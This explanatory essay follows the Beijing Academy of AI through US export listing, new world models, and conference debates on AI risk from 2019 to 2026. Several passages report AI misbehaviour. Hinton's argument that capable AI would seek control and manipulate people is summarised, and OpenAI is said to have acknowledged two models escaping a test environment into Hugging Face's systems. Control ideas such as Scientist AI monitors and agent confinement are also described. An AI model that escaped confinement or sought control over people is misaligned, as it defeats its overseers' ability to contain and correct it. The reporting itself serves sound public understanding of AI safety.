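The United States added several Zhipu companies to the Entity List in January 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), and added BAAI itself on March 25. The Bureau of Industry and Security's March announcement, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), lists BAAI among 80 organisations from China and several other countries.

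The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), requires a licence for anything that US export regulations cover, and officials presume that they will refuse it. The rule also covers some goods made abroad, which can include an AI chip from a Taiwanese factory that relies on American technology. Gao had worried about this kind of dependence in 2019, and it now affected BAAI too.

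The bureau's stated reason was that BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation. It said that "these entities" had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence, but it did not say which of them had done what, and it published no evidence.

BAAI called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and described itself as a private non-profit institution (MLex, *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion*, 2025). "Private" is a questionable description of a body that the city set up and largely paid for. BAAI also argued that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). Neither point settles the matter, because an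 army can download an open model, and an institute can publish most of its work and still do some for the military. But outsiders can't easily check the accusation either.

The listing has not stopped BAAI's research. It may have helped that BAAI already had its own computing platform, Jiuding, which offered 1,000 petaflops by 2022 and could run on several makes of chip. By then Chinese companies were competing to build language models, and BAAI has since moved towards subjects where the commercial race is less crowded. Its newer models carry the name WuJie (悟界) instead of WuDao. In June 2026 it released three, as 高 (2026) reported in *2026北京智源大会开幕*:

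- Brainμ 1.0, for data from neuroscience
- OpenComplex 2.5, for discovering drugs
- Physis-v0.1, a "world model", meaning one that predicts how physical surroundings will change

Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's current director, described the change as a move from predicting the next word to predicting the next physical state, according to 每日经济新闻's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026). For example, while a language model learns which word tends to follow "the cup fell off the", a world model would have to predict where the cup lands and whether it breaks.

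BAAI called Brainμ and Physis world firsts, much as Huang had called Objects365 the world's largest. There is more evidence for judging Brainμ, since BAAI and a Tsinghua team have published research based on the Brainμ line in *Science*. It is too early to judge Physis, which is version 0.1 of a kind of model that nobody has yet got working well.

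## How did the conference change after 2019?

Attendance at the BAAI Conference grew from about 1,500 people in 2019 to more than 10,000 in June 2026. BAAI also reported over five million online viewers for 2026 in a press release carried by Barchart (2026). The event moved from autumn to early summer and became known as the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the variety show that much of China watches at New Year. AI risk received more attention than in 2019, but the increase was not steady. It was a particular focus in 2023, while in 2026 it was one of many topics at a conference mainly about world models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

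### The 2022 ethics forum

BAAI held the fourth conference online over three days from May 31, 2022, with more than 200 leading experts, according to the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2022 BAAI Conference Kicks Off* (2022). It ran the ethics and governance forum with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which published an account titled *Advancing AI trustworthiness: From Principles to Practices* (2022).

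Zhao Zhiyun, who headed an AI research centre at the science ministry, told the forum that more than 100 documents on AI ethics and governance had appeared around the world. The speakers mostly discussed how to apply the existing principles, because another list would have added little. Wendell Wallach, one of the guests BAAI had announced in 2019, compared the laws of China, the United States and the European Union. He thought China was moving fast and running large experiments that other countries could learn from.

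Chen Xiaoping of the University of Science and Technology of China listed three challenges: rationality, controllability and social impact. He said each needed its own approach. This is sensible, since a law against biased lending does not keep a system under its operator's control.

Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, closed with five suggestions: a governance mechanism, laws and standards that people actually implement, more teaching of AI ethics, more international cooperation, and a system for evaluation, early warning and control. The last went furthest beyond the Beijing AI Principles, because early warning requires somebody to watch AI systems and step in. But I-AIIG's account doesn't specify any warning signs or who would act on them. It also doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, which the Beijing principles had covered three years earlier.

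### Hinton, Altman and LeCun in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT six months after that forum, and the next conference was very different. It opened on June 9, 2023, with "a particular focus" on AI risks and ethics, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). The speakers included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

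Altman called for international cooperation on AI safety and wanted Chinese researchers to contribute to it. Hinton gave a more worrying talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence". Many copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then pool the changes to their connections, so every copy gains what the others learned. People have to share what they learn in sentences, which is far slower. Hinton therefore thought digital intelligence might overtake ours. He also expected a very capable system to seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal, and to be good at manipulating people into giving it that control. He had no solution and hoped younger researchers would find one.

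Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed, telling the conference that AI was "nowhere near reaching human level intelligence", according to the rough transcript published by PingWest (2023). Some systems could pass law exams, but no household robot could clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old learns in minutes.

LeCun also had a mathematical argument against language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and these errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. He concluded that developers could not fix this without redesigning the systems.

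The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. A model can correct its own mistakes, so a wrong token need not ruin the answer. Bowen Zhou, who discussed language research with Christopher Manning at the 2019 conference, now directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2026 he said that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5% to 88% in a year, according to Science and Technology Daily's *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (2026). Programs often contain thousands of tokens, so models could not write them this reliably if one token in a hundred were a fatal error.

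LeCun wanted to replace such systems with ones built around a world model. The machine would predict the result of several courses of action and choose the one with the lowest "cost". Designers would hard-wire some costs as safety guardrails. A kitchen robot, for instance, would not swing a knife near someone because the predicted cost would be too high. LeCun said designers could guarantee that such a machine would meet its safety objectives, though he acknowledged that nobody had built the full system.

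This guarantee covers only the dangers that the designers thought of and that the machine predicts correctly. If the designers forgot about hot oil, the robot could meet every objective and still burn someone.

The debate about catastrophic risk from AI began before the 2023 conference. Ten days before it opened, Hinton, Altman and Russell signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yi Zeng, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, signed it too. BAAI gave the subject a large Chinese audience, but it also used the conference to release a new series of open-source WuDao models.

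### Huang Tiejun's levels of AGI

In 2019 Huang had voiced his fears about strong AI at the separate Beijing Forum. At the 2024 BAAI Conference he presented a scale of AI development and its dangers, and he went through it again in June 2026, as Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) reported:

- **Level 0:** AI's cognition is below the human level, and the main danger is misuse. Huang considers this stage over.
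- **Level 1:** AI surpasses people in cognition, which he says is happening now. People must choose between "lying flat" and trusting it rationally.
- **Level 2:** AI with a body surpasses people, around 2035, and they can no longer control it physically.
- **Level 3:** Perception and cognition combine to produce consciousness, and the machines "rise".
- **Level 4:** AI becomes aware of itself, and people may become an inferior species.
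- **Level 5:** AI leaves human knowledge and the architecture of the brain behind, and may explore the universe alone.

These are startling predictions from the chair of a government-backed institute, and Huanqiu printed them without comment. Their order is questionable. Huang ties the loss of physical control to robots, but software can escape its limits without a body. According to China News Service's *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The scale also makes consciousness a stage on the way to the worst outcomes, but Hinton's argument does not depend on it, since a system can seek control because control is useful, whether or not it feels anything.

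### Safety at the 2025 and 2026 conferences

Yin Yong, who had spoken at the 2019 conference as vice-mayor, opened the 2025 conference on June 6 as mayor. He promised support for talent, open-source models and new uses of AI in industry, according to the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). The office's summary contains nothing about risk. The official tone had hardly changed in six years, and Yin's two speeches are the fairest comparison available because he was speaking for the same city at the same event.

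Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, gave a keynote on the catastrophic risks of AI agents that people cannot control. That week he had launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used to check agents. Before an agent ran a command on a power company's computers, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the command if that chance was too high. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, gave the other keynote. He was wary of calls for central control of AI and preferred cooperation among people and machines with different goals.

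In June 2026 the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie spoke on "Security For AI Agents". According to a condensed account in HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026), he wanted stronger confinement, which limits what an agent can reach, and more use of formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI acknowledged the following month, was a failure of confinement. China.org.cn's *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026) reported that Diffie also predicted machines would be "doing everything" by 2050 or earlier and people would not be able to do without them. Confinement would be hard to maintain then, because people would have to give the machines access to nearly everything.

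Andrew Barto, who developed reinforcement learning with Sutton, warned about badly specified rewards. His warning also applies to LeCun's hard-wired costs, and BAAI has since taken up world models itself. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, led its report with BAAI's new world model and put AI safety last in a list of topics. Huanqiu counted three forums on agents, up from one the year before, and another three on robots and world models, but mentioned none on safety.

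One roundtable discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. The participants were BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, and researchers from Tsinghua, Xiaomi and Singapore. According to BAAI's press release, they agreed that "self-evolving AI" might become a catalyst for future advances. The release doesn't mention any discussion of what could go wrong, though Huang and the founder of Alibaba's cloud business talked about the risks of agents in another session. Researchers seem to have been more worried than the press release suggests. A reporter who attended wrote about the conference for the American magazine WIRED in *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too* (2026). According to Spider's Web (2026), a Polish technology site, researchers in both China and the United States feared an AI equivalent of Chernobyl.

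### From Li Meng to *Qiushi*

Five months later, the strongest official warning came from outside the conference. Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* appeared on November 16, 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI would rapidly improve itself, it might develop goals that people had not intended and even threaten human survival. An extract on the journal's website repeated the passage on November 27, which suggests that the editors stood by it.

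In 2019 Li Meng, the vice-minister, told researchers not to fear that strong AI was about to arrive. Qing Yuan treated loss of control as a danger with visible early signs. The two texts are not quite comparable, because Li was encouraging an audience of scientists and Qing Yuan was writing about diplomacy, and neither announced a policy. Still, *Qiushi* probably would not have printed Qing Yuan's passage in 2019.

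The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest is about poorer countries' lack of AI, and about unnamed states that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing Yuan wanted red lines, early-warning systems and AI that always stays under human control, but recommended that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it postpones cooperation on the threat to human survival, and an intelligence explosion might not allow much time.

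The warning also does not mean that Beijing wants to slow down. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, officials had dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

### Why did official concern grow?

Most of the change in official documents is recent. In April 2025 China completed its first national standards for generative AI security, which list 31 risks, including discrimination and violations of "core socialist values". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), an early preparatory document also mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but the drafters removed these risks. By September 2026 a new national safety framework was warning that AI might show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke.

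The obvious explanation is that AI had become much more capable. The systems of 2019 were narrow, but by 2026 there were agents that could write software and break into computers, and some of the strongest were Chinese. Zhou Li (2026) reports in *从技术变革到全球治理* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, ranked ahead of American models and first overall in a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Qing Yuan cited AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems that year. Officials now had reason to worry about controlling AI even if they didn't believe in a distant superintelligence.

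Senior politicians were also paying more attention, though mainly at another event. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Xinhua reported that he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and called for it to be safe, reliable and controllable. Qing Yuan quoted the speech in an essay and called it the fundamental guide to the subject, but did not mention BAAI or its conference.

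Chinese scientists also made their case outside the conference. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which Zeng told a *People's Daily* commentator that it was "better to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety. Bengio, Russell and two Tsinghua scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, have run a series of international dialogues on AI safety since October 2023, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, attended the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, where participants drafted a statement on red lines for AI, as ChinaTalk reported. BAAI also helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, according to I-AIIG. BAAI's people may well have influenced officials through these channels, but there is no direct evidence that the conference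 did.
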